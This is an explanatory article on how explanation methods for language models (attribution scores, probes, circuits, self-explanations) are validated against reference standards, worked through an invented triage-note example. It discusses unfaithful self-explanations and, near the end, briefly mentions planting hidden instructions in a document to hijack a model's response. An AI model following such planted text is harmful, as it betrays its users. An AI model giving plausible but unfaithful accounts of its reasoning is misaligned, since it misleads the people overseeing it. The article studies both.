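# How explanation methods for generative language models are validated against ground truth or expert judgement

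## Kinds of explanation and what each can be checked against

A generative language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Chatbots run on such models, as do programs that draft letters or sort medical notes. An explanation method produces a claim about why a model gave an output. Some methods score the words of the prompt, some examine the numbers inside the network, and others just ask the model.

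Validating an explanation method requires a reference standard to compare its claims against, such as a measured effect, a known answer or an expert's annotation. An explanation can agree well with one standard and badly with another, so the choice of standard matters, but it often gets little attention. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods that examine model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often validate their methods by whether the results look intuitively right, without rigorous tests.

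### How a language model writes a sentence

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes the probability that it comes next. The program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. It may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

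P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Within one run, every token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

An activation is the set of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token. The feed-forward part of a layer processes each position separately. Attention brings in information from earlier positions through several parallel units called heads. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each position up to and including that one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into proportions that add up to one, called attention weights. The head then combines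 another vector from each of these positions in those proportions and adds the result to the current activation.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the activation at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### A triage note, explained in several ways

Here is an invented case, to which later sections return. A hospital feeds emergency triage notes to a language model, which writes a priority and a suspected condition. A nurse enters:

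> Female, 71, brought in by daughter. Confused since this morning. Temp 38.9, heart rate 118, BP 92/54, breathing rate 24. Treated for urinary infection last week. Sepsis screen sent.

The model writes "urgent, suspected sepsis". (Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A sepsis screen is a set of tests that staff order when they already suspect it.)

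An attribution method would return a score for each part of the note, usually as a heat map, with perhaps 0.30 for "38.9", 0.25 for "92/54" and almost nothing for "daughter". What a score means depends on how the method computes it. If the method deletes tokens one at a time, 0.30 means that the probability of the output falls by 0.30 when "38.9" is removed. If it uses gradients, the score describes how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the token's vector. The heat map doesn't show which of these a score measures. Neither kind of score shows what the model did with the temperature afterwards. Barez and colleagues point out that input attribution identifies which inputs matter but does not explain the computation between input and output.

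Attention weights are read directly from the model's computation, so they do not need to be estimated. A plot might show that, just before the model wrote "sepsis", one head in layer 20 gave "infection" a weight of 0.4. This means that the vector from that position had a weight of 0.4 in the head's weighted sum. It may not have contributed 40 per cent of the head's output, because the vectors in the sum differ in length. Anyone who presents an attention map as an explanation is making the further claim that this step affected the model's choice of "sepsis".

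A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Suppose a probe on layer 15 can tell whether a patient has an infection, with 94 per cent accuracy over thousands of notes. The claim is that the activations contain this information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. The probe alone cannot show whether the model used that information to produce its answer, because a model can carry information that it never uses.

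Some explanations describe a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of a large dictionary, and a person or another language model then describes each feature in words. For the triage note, the active features might include one labelled "signs of serious infection". This label implies both that the feature becomes active on texts about serious infection and not on others, and that it pushes the model's output in the direction a reader would expect from the label. The first claim can be true without the second, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory.

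Circuits are the most ambitious kind of explanation. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that supposedly carries out a particular computation, such as a few attention heads that copy information about the vital signs to later positions and a feed-forward block that combines it. Researchers usually require a circuit to be both necessary, meaning that the model no longer outputs "sepsis" when the circuit is disabled, and sufficient, meaning that the model still outputs "sepsis" when everything outside the circuit is replaced with reference values.

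A self-explanation is any account that a model writes of its own output. Asked why it gave an answer, a model might write that the patient has a fever, a fast heart rate and low blood pressure after a recent infection, which together suggest sepsis. Readers would ordinarily take this to mean that those findings led to the answer. A model can write its reasoning before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it, as a justification. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) represents these two orders as different probability models. With a chain of thought, the model generates reasoning from the note, then an answer from the note and the reasoning. With a later justification, it generates the answer first, then an explanation from the note and the answer. The later justification therefore cannot have influenced the answer, while a chain of thought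 could have, though the model may have ignored it.

These claims also differ in scope. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) separates local explainability, which concerns a particular prediction, from mechanistic interpretability, which concerns the model's inner workings. A heat map concerns this patient's note, but the probe's 94 per cent figure describes the model over thousands of notes, so applying it to the 71-year-old woman requires a further inference.

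### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

Suppose that the triage model relies almost entirely on the last three words of the note, "Sepsis screen sent". In its training data, that phrase nearly always appeared in the notes of patients whom doctors went on to record as suspected sepsis. Without the phrase, the model writes "routine, urinary infection", even though the fever and low blood pressure are still in the note. The self-explanation above is then plausible, because any doctor would accept it, but unfaithful, because it leaves out the phrase the model relied on. A heat map that highlights only "Sepsis screen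 sent" is faithful, but the same doctor may well dismiss it because ordering a test is not a symptom.

The doctor is right about how one ought to reason about such a patient, but her judgement is not evidence of how this model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it has legal consequences.

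Whether the answer is correct is also a separate matter. If the woman turns out to have a drug reaction, not sepsis, the heat map on "Sepsis screen sent" is as faithful as before, and more useful because it shows where the error came from. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that an explanation can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind a wrong prediction. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg object to testing faithfulness against human "gold" labels. A test that rewards the medically right reasons lowers a method's score when the model went wrong and the method reported its reasoning accurately.

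### Why nobody can look up the model's reason

Ideally, one would open the model, find the true reason for its output and compare the explanation with it. In one sense all the information is available, because a researcher with access to the network can record every activation. Ferrando and colleagues show that, if one treats the normalisation steps between layers as fixed, the final score for a token like "sepsis" is a sum of terms, one for each attention head, each feed-forward block and the starting vector.

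But no term in that sum has the form "because of the blood pressure". A reason is a summary of the arithmetic, and whoever writes it must choose the units (tokens, heads, features or medical concepts) and which of the many small contributions to leave out. They must also choose whether to compare the note with a version that has no temperature or one that has a normal temperature. Two researchers could choose differently and both describe the same computation correctly.

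Redundancy makes deletion tests even harder to interpret. If the fever and the low blood pressure would each be enough for "urgent", deleting either one alone changes nothing, and someone relying on a naive test would conclude that neither mattered. Networks have similar redundancy internally. Barez and colleagues observe that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, and Ferrando and colleagues describe "self-repair", in which later components compensate when a researcher disables an earlier one. An intervention therefore measures what the damaged model does, which differs somewhat from what the intact model did.

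Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model can report the reason for its own output, because it produces its explanation by the same process as its predictions, without access to information about that process. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which covered 18 models, found that self-explanations helped to predict a model's behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones. This suggests that models have some advantage in describing themselves, though their self-explanations still need to be checked.

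So every test of faithfulness works through a proxy, as Sun stresses, and every proxy brings assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three of them beneath the tests of their day, without endorsing any:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A triage model that uses blood pressure and one that uses "sepsis screen sent" would give the same output on the note above, so agreement on a limited set of notes proves little.
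- The prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that "similar" is a slippery notion for language models, which can change their answer when someone removes a comma.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Doctors read a fast heart rate differently when blood pressure is low, and a model may do so too.

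Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that strict faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation approximates the computation, loses information, and so will deviate from it somewhere. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems right, and it changes what a validation study should show. One counterexample is not enough to reject a method, but the method does need to be tested on the task where it will be used, since an average score on some other task does not establish that it is faithful enough for triage notes.

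### The reference standards

In place of the missing record, researchers use five kinds of evidence.

| Reference standard | In the triage example | What agreement would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of an intervention | Delete "Sepsis screen sent", or replace the activation of one component, and measure the change in the probability of "sepsis" | The explanation gives the right size or ranking of effects for this kind of change | Whether another kind of change gives the same ranking; whether the altered note or activation is so unusual that the model behaves abnormally |
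| Constructed known answer | Train a model to write "urgent" whenever the note contains "Bay 4", then see whether the method finds those words | The method can find a cause of this kind when there is one | Whether it finds causes that arise in ordinary training, which may be more diffuse |
| Prediction of new behaviour | An observer reads the explanation and predicts the output for the same note with normal blood pressure | The explanation carries information about how the model treats related notes | Whether the model works internally as described, since a wrong story can predict well |
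| Expert annotation | Emergency doctors mark the findings that support "suspected sepsis" | The explanation resembles the reasoning of these experts (plausibility) | Whether the model used those findings |
| User decisions | Nurses accept or override the model's rating, with and without the explanation | The explanation helps these users with this task | Why it helps, and whether it is faithful |

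Measured effects come closest to ground truth, but they depend on how the measurement is made. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a component as the model's score on the normal run minus its score on a run in which a reference value replaces that component's activation. They then correlate those effects with the explanation's importance scores across many inputs. Two laboratories that choose different reference values could therefore measure different effects for the same attention head. Ferrando and colleagues list zeros, an average over other inputs, the value from one other input, and values from a run with random noise in the input as possible reference values. They caution that zeros and noise can push the network away from its normal activations.

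A constructed known answer removes that ambiguity, because the researchers built the cause in themselves. But Sun remarks, about tests of chains of thought, that such ground truth remains tied to the particular task and construction. A method that finds "Bay 4" has shown that it can find a distinct verbal trigger, but it might still miss a habit of rating elderly patients as slightly more urgent.

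To test how well an explanation helps observers predict new behaviour, researchers usually take the observers' accuracy at predicting the model's output with the explanation and subtract their accuracy without it. Although Jacovi and Goldberg bar human judgement from tests of faithfulness, the observers here can be human because they predict the output rather than rate the explanation, and their predictions are checked against what the model actually outputs.

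How well an explanation agrees with expert annotations depends on who the experts are and how much they agree with each other. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a layperson may be convinced by an explanation full of medical terms when a doctor would spot the flaw.

User decisions seem to be the most practical standard, and they may be the right one for deciding whether to deploy a tool, but they don't show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as a claim about the model. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users reach a goal, as a third property alongside faithfulness and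 plausibility.

### When the output is free text

A classifier that sorts notes into "urgent" and "routine" has one output to explain and one probability to measure when the note changes. A generative triage model writes a phrase, and the probability of each token in it may depend on different parts of the note.

A single attribution score for a whole output can hide which part of the output each input affects. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.80, then ", suspected" 0.70 and "sepsis" 0.60, so the whole phrase has a probability of 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.336. Deleting the blood pressure lowers "urgent" to 0.40, while deleting the sentence about the urinary infection lowers "sepsis" to 0.30. If the other probabilities stay the same, either deletion reduces the phrase's probability to 0.168. Both deletions would therefore get the same score, even though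 the first bears on how fast someone sees the patient and the second on what they look for.

The model's own output also becomes part of its input. When it writes "sepsis", an attribution method may assign much of the score to "urgent, suspected", which the model has already written. That attribution can be accurate without helping the nurse.

Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability. If a deletion moves probability from "sepsis" to "septicaemia", the score for "sepsis" drops sharply although the medical content has hardly changed. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of attribution for language models, because its scores do not separate grammatical fit from meaning. As a remedy they point to contrastive attribution, which explains the difference between the scores of two tokens, for example why the model wrote "sepsis" and not "dehydration".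 This explanation is more specific, but someone has to choose the alternative, and "pneumonia" could produce a different heat map.

Because the model samples its output, chance affects what it writes. If "sepsis" has a probability of 0.60, about four runs in ten will continue with something else. An explanation can account for that probability, but nothing in the note explains why a particular run produced "sepsis". Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that self-explanations also vary from run to run, and that a single run is weak evidence for or against faithfulness. Researchers who can read the model's probabilities avoid part of this problem by keeping the original phrase fixed and measuring how probable it is under each altered note. Some commercial models don't provide probabilities, so researchers must collect many outputs and decide which of them mean the same thing. They do this with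 a matching rule or a second language model, and either can make mistakes.

Finally, researchers have to choose which part of the output to explain. Most current circuit-finding methods identify the computation behind a single token, and Barez and colleagues report that behaviour that spans many tokens remains hard to isolate and summarise. If the triage model also wrote a paragraph of treatment advice, researchers would have to state beforehand which word or sentence they were explaining, and a successful validation would apply only to that part.

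## Testing attribution scores by changing the prompt

If an attribution method gives one sentence of the prompt most of the credit for an output, deleting that sentence should make the output much less probable. Most tests of attribution rely on this idea, but so do many attribution methods, so the tests are less independent of the methods they evaluate than they appear.

### How the methods compute their scores

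The prompt is split into d parts, such as sentences, and the model's response stays fixed. The value v(S) is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives this response when the prompt contains only the parts in the set S. Finding v(S) doesn't require generating any text, because a single run of the model over the shortened prompt and the existing response gives the probability of every response token.

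Leave-one-out removes one part at a time:

score of part i = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i)

This takes d + 1 runs of the model.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the parts to an empty prompt in a random order. The Shapley value of part i is the average amount by which v rises when i arrives:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

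Computing the exact sum requires v for every subset, which means 2ᵈ runs. The five sentences of the triage note require 32 runs, but an article of 98 sentences would require about 3 × 10²⁹, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders.

Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals. It starts from a reference input x′, for instance one in which every token has the same uninformative vector, and moves in a straight line to the real input x, adding up the gradients on the way:

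IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the log-probability of the response and xᵢ is one number in a token's vector. A token's score is the sum of the values the formula gives for the numbers in its vector. The scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a chosen number of points, from about twenty to several hundred, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass through the model.

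Layer-wise relevance propagation begins with the output's score and passes it back through the network. Each unit k divides the relevance it has received, Rₖ, among the units j that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed (activation aⱼ times weight wⱼₖ):

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ′ aⱼ′wⱼ′ₖ ] × Rₖ

The method takes one forward and one backward pass. Its formula doesn't cover attention, which multiplies activations by each other, so anyone applying it to a language model has to choose extra rules for attention.

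The last approach fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the language model's behaviour. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) delete each sentence of the prompt with probability one half, record the probability p of the original response, and repeat this with new random deletions. They then fit a linear regression that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences were present, and use each sentence's weight as its score. A penalty in the regression pushes most weights to zero, which is consistent with their finding that most of the statements they studied depended on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 rounds of random deletion were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences, fewer than leave-one-out would need.

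| Method | Access needed | Cost in general | Cost for 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Response probabilities | d + 1 runs | 99 |
| Shapley, exact | Response probabilities | 2ᵈ runs | About 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Shapley, 100 sampled orders | Response probabilities | About 100 × d runs | About 9,800 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | Gradients | 20 forward and 20 backward runs | The same |
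| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights and activations | 1 forward and 1 backward run | The same |
| ContextCite | Response probabilities | As many runs as deletions | 32 in the example above |

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace these disagreements to choices that a heat map doesn't show, such as how the method defines a feature's absence and which reference it compares the input with. They say it is usually a mistake to ask which of two methods is correct without saying what the score is for.

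### Two sentences, one fever

Suppose a triage note reports the same fever in two sentences. Either sentence alone raises the log-probability of the response by 4, and adding the other changes nothing. If we set v to 0 for the note with neither sentence, v is 4 with either sentence or both.

Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 4 − 4 = 0. The Shapley value gives each sentence 2, because a sentence adds 4 in the half of the orders where it comes before the other and 0 in the half where it comes after.

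Leave-one-out correctly shows that the response would not have been different had the nurse left out either one of the sentences. But the two zeros don't mean that the model ignored the fever. Shapley is the right method for dividing the total effect of 4 between the sentences, and its scores show that the fever mattered. However, the value 2 isn't the effect of any actual edit, because deleting one sentence from the full note changes the log-probability by 0, and adding one to a note with neither changes it by 4. The way to test whether the model used the fever is to delete both sentences together.

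A linear surrogate also gives each sentence a weight of 2 here (before the penalty, and treating the 4 as a change on the regression's own scale). Its best fit has a constant of 1, so it predicts 1 with neither sentence, 3 with one and 5 with both, while the true values are 0, 4 and 4. Every prediction is off by 1 because a linear formula can't represent a case where either sentence alone has the same effect as both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' 98-sentence example was easier to fit because the effects of its two important sentences were nearly additive.

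### The deletion test, step by step

A deletion test turns scores into predictions that can fail:

1. Fix the response, or the phrase within it that needs explaining.
2. Compute the scores and rank the parts of the prompt.
3. Delete the top k parts and measure the log-probability of the same response.
4. Restore the prompt, keep only the top k parts, and measure again.
5. Do the same with k parts chosen at random, many times over, and average.

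DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, named the two measurements comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They defined them as differences in the probability of the predicted class. A response of fifty tokens has a probability so close to zero that such differences would vanish, so for generated text it makes sense to use logarithms. With x for the prompt, e for the selected parts and r for the response:

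comprehensiveness = log P(r | x) − log P(r | x without e)

sufficiency = log P(r | x) − log P(r | e alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because deleting the selected parts hurts, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those parts hurts very little. (The second name is unfortunate, since a low number means that the parts suffice.)

For the triage note, take "urgent, suspected sepsis" as the response, with its earlier probability of 0.336 and hence a log-probability of −1.09. Suppose that deleting each sentence lowers the log-probability by these invented amounts, and that the effects add up:

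| Sentence | Drop when deleted |
|---|---|
| Female, 71, brought in by daughter. | 0.0 |
| Confused since this morning. | 0.4 |
| Temp 38.9, heart rate 118, BP 92/54, breathing rate 24. | 2.0 |
| Treated for urinary infection last week. | 0.6 |
| Sepsis screen sent. | 3.0 |

A method that picks the sepsis screen and the vital signs has a comprehensiveness of 5.0, because deleting both sentences lowers the log-probability by 5.0, to −6.09. Its sufficiency is 1.0, because keeping only those two sentences lowers the log-probability by 1.0, to −2.09. Deleting two sentences at random removes each sentence with probability 0.4, so the average drop is 0.4 × 6.0 = 2.4. Keeping only two random sentences lowers the log-probability by 3.6 on average.

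Suppose a second method picks the vital signs and the confusion, as a doctor might. Its comprehensiveness is 2.4 and its sufficiency is 3.6, the same as random choice. Without that baseline, its comprehensiveness would look respectable, because a drop of 2.4 divides the probability of the response by 11.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency always add up to 6.0 in this example, so either can be calculated from the other. This is no longer true when parts of the prompt interact. In the fever case, an explanation that includes only one of the two sentences has a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is as bad as irrelevant text. Both measures are needed to show that the explanation includes enough evidence for the response but not all of it.

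The result also depends on k, so DeYoung and colleagues average over deletions of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. For a classifier of film reviews, they measured a comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, an earlier surrogate method, and 0.058 for random scores. Other researchers delete the parts one after another, plot the probability of the response after each deletion, and report the area under the curve. A smaller area means that the probability fell sooner.

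They also found a real case like the doctor's ranking. On reports of medical trials, one classifier's attention weights agreed far better than random scores with the evidence that annotators had marked (0.506 against 0.014, on a scale up to 1). Yet deleting the highly weighted words affected the prediction no more than deleting random ones (a comprehensiveness of −0.002 against −0.001). The classifier was weak, which limits what one can conclude, but gradient scores for the same classifier reached a comprehensiveness of 0.046.

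Comprehensiveness tests only the top-ranked sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the linear datamodeling score, which takes all the scores into account. They delete random sets of sentences from the prompt, add up the scores of the sentences that remain, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities the model gives the original response. A method does well if it can predict which of two shortened prompts will lower that probability more.

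### Results for generated text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both measures on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require facts from several documents, and news articles to summarise. The responses came from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small open models. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient sizes, average attention weights and similarity in meaning between source and response. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so a result for one model doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

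When Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain a statement late in a response, they keep everything the model wrote before it. This is a problem for models that reason before they answer. If the triage model first writes "the patient has signs of serious infection" and then "urgent", the reasoning sentence stays in the context even after the vital signs are removed from the prompt, and may be enough to keep "urgent" probable.

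Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence back through the reasoning. They apply an ordinary attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and everything the model has written so far. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1. This gives a matrix A, and the total influence, through any number of intermediate steps, is

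Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose "urgent" draws 0.1 of its score from the vital signs, 0.3 from "Sepsis screen sent" and 0.6 from the reasoning sentence, which itself drew 0.8 from the vital signs and 0.2 from the screen. Looking only at direct influence, the screen matters three times as much as the vital signs. Adding the indirect route gives the vital signs 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and the screen 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, which reverses the order.

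Walker and Ewetz compared five attribution methods with and without the graph. They used 500 examples from MorehopQA, which requires several steps of reasoning over long texts, and 500 from a task of listing facts. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the graph version had a smaller area under the deletion curve in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11 per cent. For a method that blanks out one sentence at a time, the area on MorehopQA fell from 0.341 to 0.307 with Llama and from 0.305 to 0.230 with Qwen. On arithmetic problems, with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the graph version again had a smaller area in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 16 per cent. They also checked the scores against distractor sentences planted in the arithmetic problems, and the graph version did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

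Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. But these comparisons only test each method against its own graph version. Without a random ordering as a baseline, we can't tell how good either is in absolute terms. The rescaling also makes a strong assumption. Every generated sentence must pass on credit totalling exactly 1, so all the credit ends up in the prompt, even for a sentence that the model wrote from general knowledge. In that case, ContextCite can correctly give every part of the prompt a score near zero.

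When a commercial model returns text without probabilities, v(S) isn't available, and researchers have to compare newly generated responses instead, which takes many calls to the model. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026), LIME adapted in this way needed 1,000 calls per prompt, for prompts averaging 15 sentences. The paper's alternative, ESCI, makes 20,000 calls in advance. It trains one network to recognise which prompt and response sentences belong together, then uses that network to train another that selects the influential prompt sentences. Explaining a new response takes no further calls, so the two methods have used the same number of calls after 20 prompts.

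To test it, they gave models a list of facts about a person and asked for a biography. They then generated new biographies from the selected facts alone, and from the list without them, and used a separate language model to score whether each new text entailed the original sentence. Their definitions differ from DeYoung and colleagues': they measure how much of the statement survives, so sufficiency should be high and comprehensiveness low. The gap between the two is the overall result. For Llama-3.1-8B:

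| Method | Survival with selected facts only | Survival without them | Gap (entailment) | Gap (log-likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| Matching strings | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| Random | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.180 |

ESCI clearly beats random selection and comes close to LIME on entailment with far less computation. The ranking reverses in the last column, which reports the probability of the original wording. There, the best method by far is string matching, which looks for facts whose words reappear in the response.

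The high survival rates without the selected facts also call for caution because, as Rezaee and colleagues note, models can fill in plausible text from memory. Their entailment score compares only entailment with contradiction and ignores the "neutral" verdict, so a text that doesn't address the original statement may still score well above zero. These faithfulness results come from open models that they treated as closed. For GPT-4o-mini, which is closed, they report how well ESCI's choices agree with those of other language models, which tests plausibility.

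### Text the model has never seen

The main objection to all these tests is that deletion creates text unlike anything in the training data. Given "Temp , heart rate , BP", a model may lower the probability of "sepsis" because the temperature is missing or because the note is gibberish, and the measured drop doesn't separate the two effects. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) say in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that in such cases the change reflects how the model extrapolates rather than the role of the deleted words.

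DeYoung and colleagues found a hint of this. LIME's sufficiency was −0.154 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, so the classifier was more confident of its answer when it saw scattered fragments than when it saw the whole passage. The fragments may have left out distracting evidence, or the classifier may just behave oddly on unusual input.

The problem is worse for some deletions than for others. A triage note still reads like a triage note after losing one sentence, but not after losing every third word, which is a good reason to delete whole sentences. The problem also affects sufficiency tests more than comprehensiveness tests, because sufficiency tests usually remove most of the text.

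One reply is to replace the deleted words with natural ones. Walker and Ewetz include a method called ReAGent, in which a second language model fills the gap with a likely alternative. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over all the alternatives. Their score for the token at position μ is

Aμ = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token μ unknown) ]

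The denominator is the average probability of the response over every possible token in position μ, with each token weighted by its probability given the rest of the prompt. These weights are calculated from the model's own probabilities using Bayes' rule. The full sum has one term for every token in the vocabulary, and each position in the prompt needs its own sum.

Natural replacement also changes what the score measures. If the temperature in the triage note is treated as a single token, and the rest of the note makes a fever 70 per cent likely, the response has a probability of 0.336 with any feverish temperature and 0.112 with a normal one. The average is 0.7 × 0.336 + 0.3 × 0.112 = 0.269, so the temperature's score is log(0.336 / 0.269) = 0.22. Writing in a normal temperature directly would give log(0.336 / 0.112) = 1.10. The score of 0.22 is low because the other findings already suggest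 a fever, so the reading adds little information. The score of 1.10 measures the effect of changing only the reading. Sarpong and Commey describe the same difference for Shapley values: filling in absent features independently of the rest gives the same answers as filling them in to fit the rest only when the features are independent, which they hardly ever are in medicine. A nurse who wants to know what would happen if the thermometer were wrong needs the score of 1.10, even though a note describing a septic patient with a normal temperature is slightly unusual.

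Another reply is to retrain the model. In ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, researchers remove the highest-scoring parts from every training and test example, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. The new model has been trained on damaged inputs, so any loss of accuracy must come from the missing information. But ROAR tests this new model instead of the original. In the fever case, if a method's top-ranked part is always just one of the two sentences, the new model will learn from the other and lose no accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on the deleted one. DeYoung and colleagues chose to reuse the existing model instead of retraining it for every fraction of deleted tokens. Repeatedly retraining a large language model would be far too expensive.

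Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs propose training the model on masked text from the start. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing text in which a mask token has replaced a random share of the tokens. Masking a word later to measure its effect therefore gives the model a kind of input that was present throughout its training. They require an attribution to have validity, meaning that the model's training covered this kind of intervention, and agreement, meaning that the effect predicted from the scores is within a stated tolerance of the measured one. Agreement is stricter than a rank correlation because it also checks the size of the effect. They report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the average of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

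This seems the cleanest answer to the objection for those who can choose how their model is trained, but it doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained without masks. Even when masked prompts are valid inputs, the scores can mispredict the effect of masking. If two sentences about a fever are redundant, masking either one alone gives it a score of 0, and adding those zeros wrongly predicts that masking both will have no effect.

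### When the method and the test are the same operation

No method can beat leave-one-out on a test that deletes the single top-ranked sentence, because leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting each sentence and ranks the one with the largest effect first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling leave-one-out an oracle for that case. ContextCite has a similar but smaller advantage on the linear datamodeling score, because it is fitted to random deletions and then evaluated on more of them.

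If a user wants to know what happens when a sentence is removed, a method that measures exactly that is the right one. But it is a mistake for a paper to present the test as neutral and conclude that gradients or attention are less faithful in general. Rezaee and colleagues regard scores based on token probabilities as circular for methods that optimise those probabilities, and they report only entailment in their comparison with methods that use a model's internals.

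A simple safeguard is to test with a different operation from the one that produced the scores. Walker and Ewetz's results allow a rough check of whether sharing the test's operation helps a method. Their test overwrites sentences with end-of-text tokens, and so does one of the attribution methods, while ReAGent uses natural replacements. On MorehopQA with Qwen 3 8B, the two methods score almost the same, at 0.305 and 0.307 without the graph and 0.230 and 0.233 with it. Sharing the operation doesn't seem to have helped much there, though one dataset is weak evidence.

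### A source that caused a statement may not support it

Deletion tests examine what caused a response, but a user who asks for sources often wants ones that support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that led the model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support or imply it. In the triage example, "Sepsis screen sent" contributes most to "suspected sepsis", while the fever and low blood pressure corroborate it.

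Corroborative and contributive attributions need different reference standards. To check a corroborative citation, someone reads the source and judges whether it backs the claim, regardless of how the model behaves. Testing a contributive attribution means deleting the source and measuring the effect on the response, and that source may well support nothing the model wrote. If the model misreads a sentence about last week's infection and writes that the patient has finished a course of antibiotics, no source supports the statement, but a contributive method should still find the sentence the model misread. In a more extreme case, Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hidden instructions in a document to hijack the response, and ContextCite ranked that text first more than 95 per cent of the time.

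To detect wrong answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the sources that had most influenced each of its answers and asked it whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than giving it the whole context again.

### Causes in the training data

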